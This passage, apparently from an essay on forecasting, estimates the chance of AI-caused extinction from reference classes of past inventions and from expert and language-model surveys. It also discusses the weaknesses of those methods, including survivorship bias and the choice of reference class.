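| Threatening inventions counted | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Laplace's rule | Starting chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 14% | 0.33% |
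| 7 | 6.25% | 11% | 0.33% |
| 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.26% |

Restricting the count to the cases nearest to AI makes the problem worse. With Freitas-Groff's prior, all five comparison cases give an estimate of 8.3%. Keeping only nuclear technology and genetic engineering, which have the highest destructive ceilings, gives 17%. Using electricity alone gives the highest estimate, 50%, even though it is the safest comparison, because a forecaster who decides that it never threatened extinction has no evidence to add to the prior.

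A short record can't rule out a high risk either. If every threatening invention had a 48% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have a 1% chance of surviving seven of them.

The historical record also has a survivorship problem, because nobody could have recorded an extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets that each develop seven threatening inventions. If each invention has a 1% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 932 planets survive. If the chance is 10%, about 478 do. Historians on every surviving planet would count zero extinctions in both cases. A record without extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a record without plane crashes, which other people would survive to count.

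One way around both problems is to count smaller disasters, which leave survivors and have happened before. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events that killed 1% of the world's population within a decade. The forecaster then has to estimate how often a technology causes a disaster of that size and how often such a disaster escalates to extinction. Both estimates are difficult, but evidence can improve them.

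### Surveys of AI catastrophe

Surveys avoid the zero by asking people for a probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the probabilities its panel gave in May and June for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The panel answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question.

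| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Expert panel | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
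| 241 language models | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | About 10% |

Forecasts depend heavily on which outcome is being estimated. The same experts who think an AI disaster of some kind is more likely than not by 2050 think one that kills a tenth of humanity is fairly unlikely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion could count as catastrophic, so these figures aren't estimates of the chance of mass death.

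Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50%. The language models were trained on what people have written about the question, so they are not an independent check.

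The panel's two scenarios are close to the normal-technology and transformative scores, so a forecaster can combine the estimates for each, weighting them by the probability of each scenario. Someone who gives slow progress a 90% chance and rapid progress a 10% chance would estimate 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. Someone who reverses those chances would get 9.2%. These figures are rough because they combine medians and leave out anything between slow and rapid progress.

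### How two forecasters can agree on generality and little else

Two forecasters can both give AI the top score for generality and still disagree at every later step.

| Step | Forecaster with normal-technology scores | Forecaster with transformative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest case | Electricity | None that is close enough |
| What sets the pace | People and organisations | AI research, which AI can speed up |
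| Timeline | Large productivity gains in about 2062 | AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers in 2028 |
| Class for catastrophe | 81 threatening inventions | Newly intelligent species |
| Chance of extinction | 0.6% | 6.7% |

Neither forecaster has made a mistake in arithmetic. Even the two timelines are compatible, since they are dates for different events.

People who agree that AI is important, or that it is general, can still disagree about timelines and risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI in 2040 on a scale of past technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that its impact would be comparable to electricity's, 24% that it would be closer to agriculture's and 11% that it would be like the rise of humans. The scale measures the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with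 similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Whether choosing a class only restates an opinion

Some critics dismiss this use of reference classes as "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Their criticism has some merit, because Freitas-Groff, like Davidson, chose the weights by intuition, and gave the most weight to the species class, which has the highest average risk of extinction.

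Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results is informative. Most classes don't support a better-than-even chance of extinction, so anyone who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome needs arguments specific to AI. Several give risks of a few per cent, so anyone who dismisses the danger has to explain why those classes don't apply.

The exercise can also change a person's mind. After collecting the classes, Freitas-Groff thought extinction was less likely and AI was more important overall than before, although the final estimates for both stayed above the base rates. This is only one person's experience, but the change suggests that Freitas-Groff was not merely restating an opinion.

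The reply is strongest when the forecaster writes down the class and the counting rule before calculating. Someone who counts seven threatening inventions, dislikes the resulting 6.25%, and then finds 74 more really is just restating an opinion.
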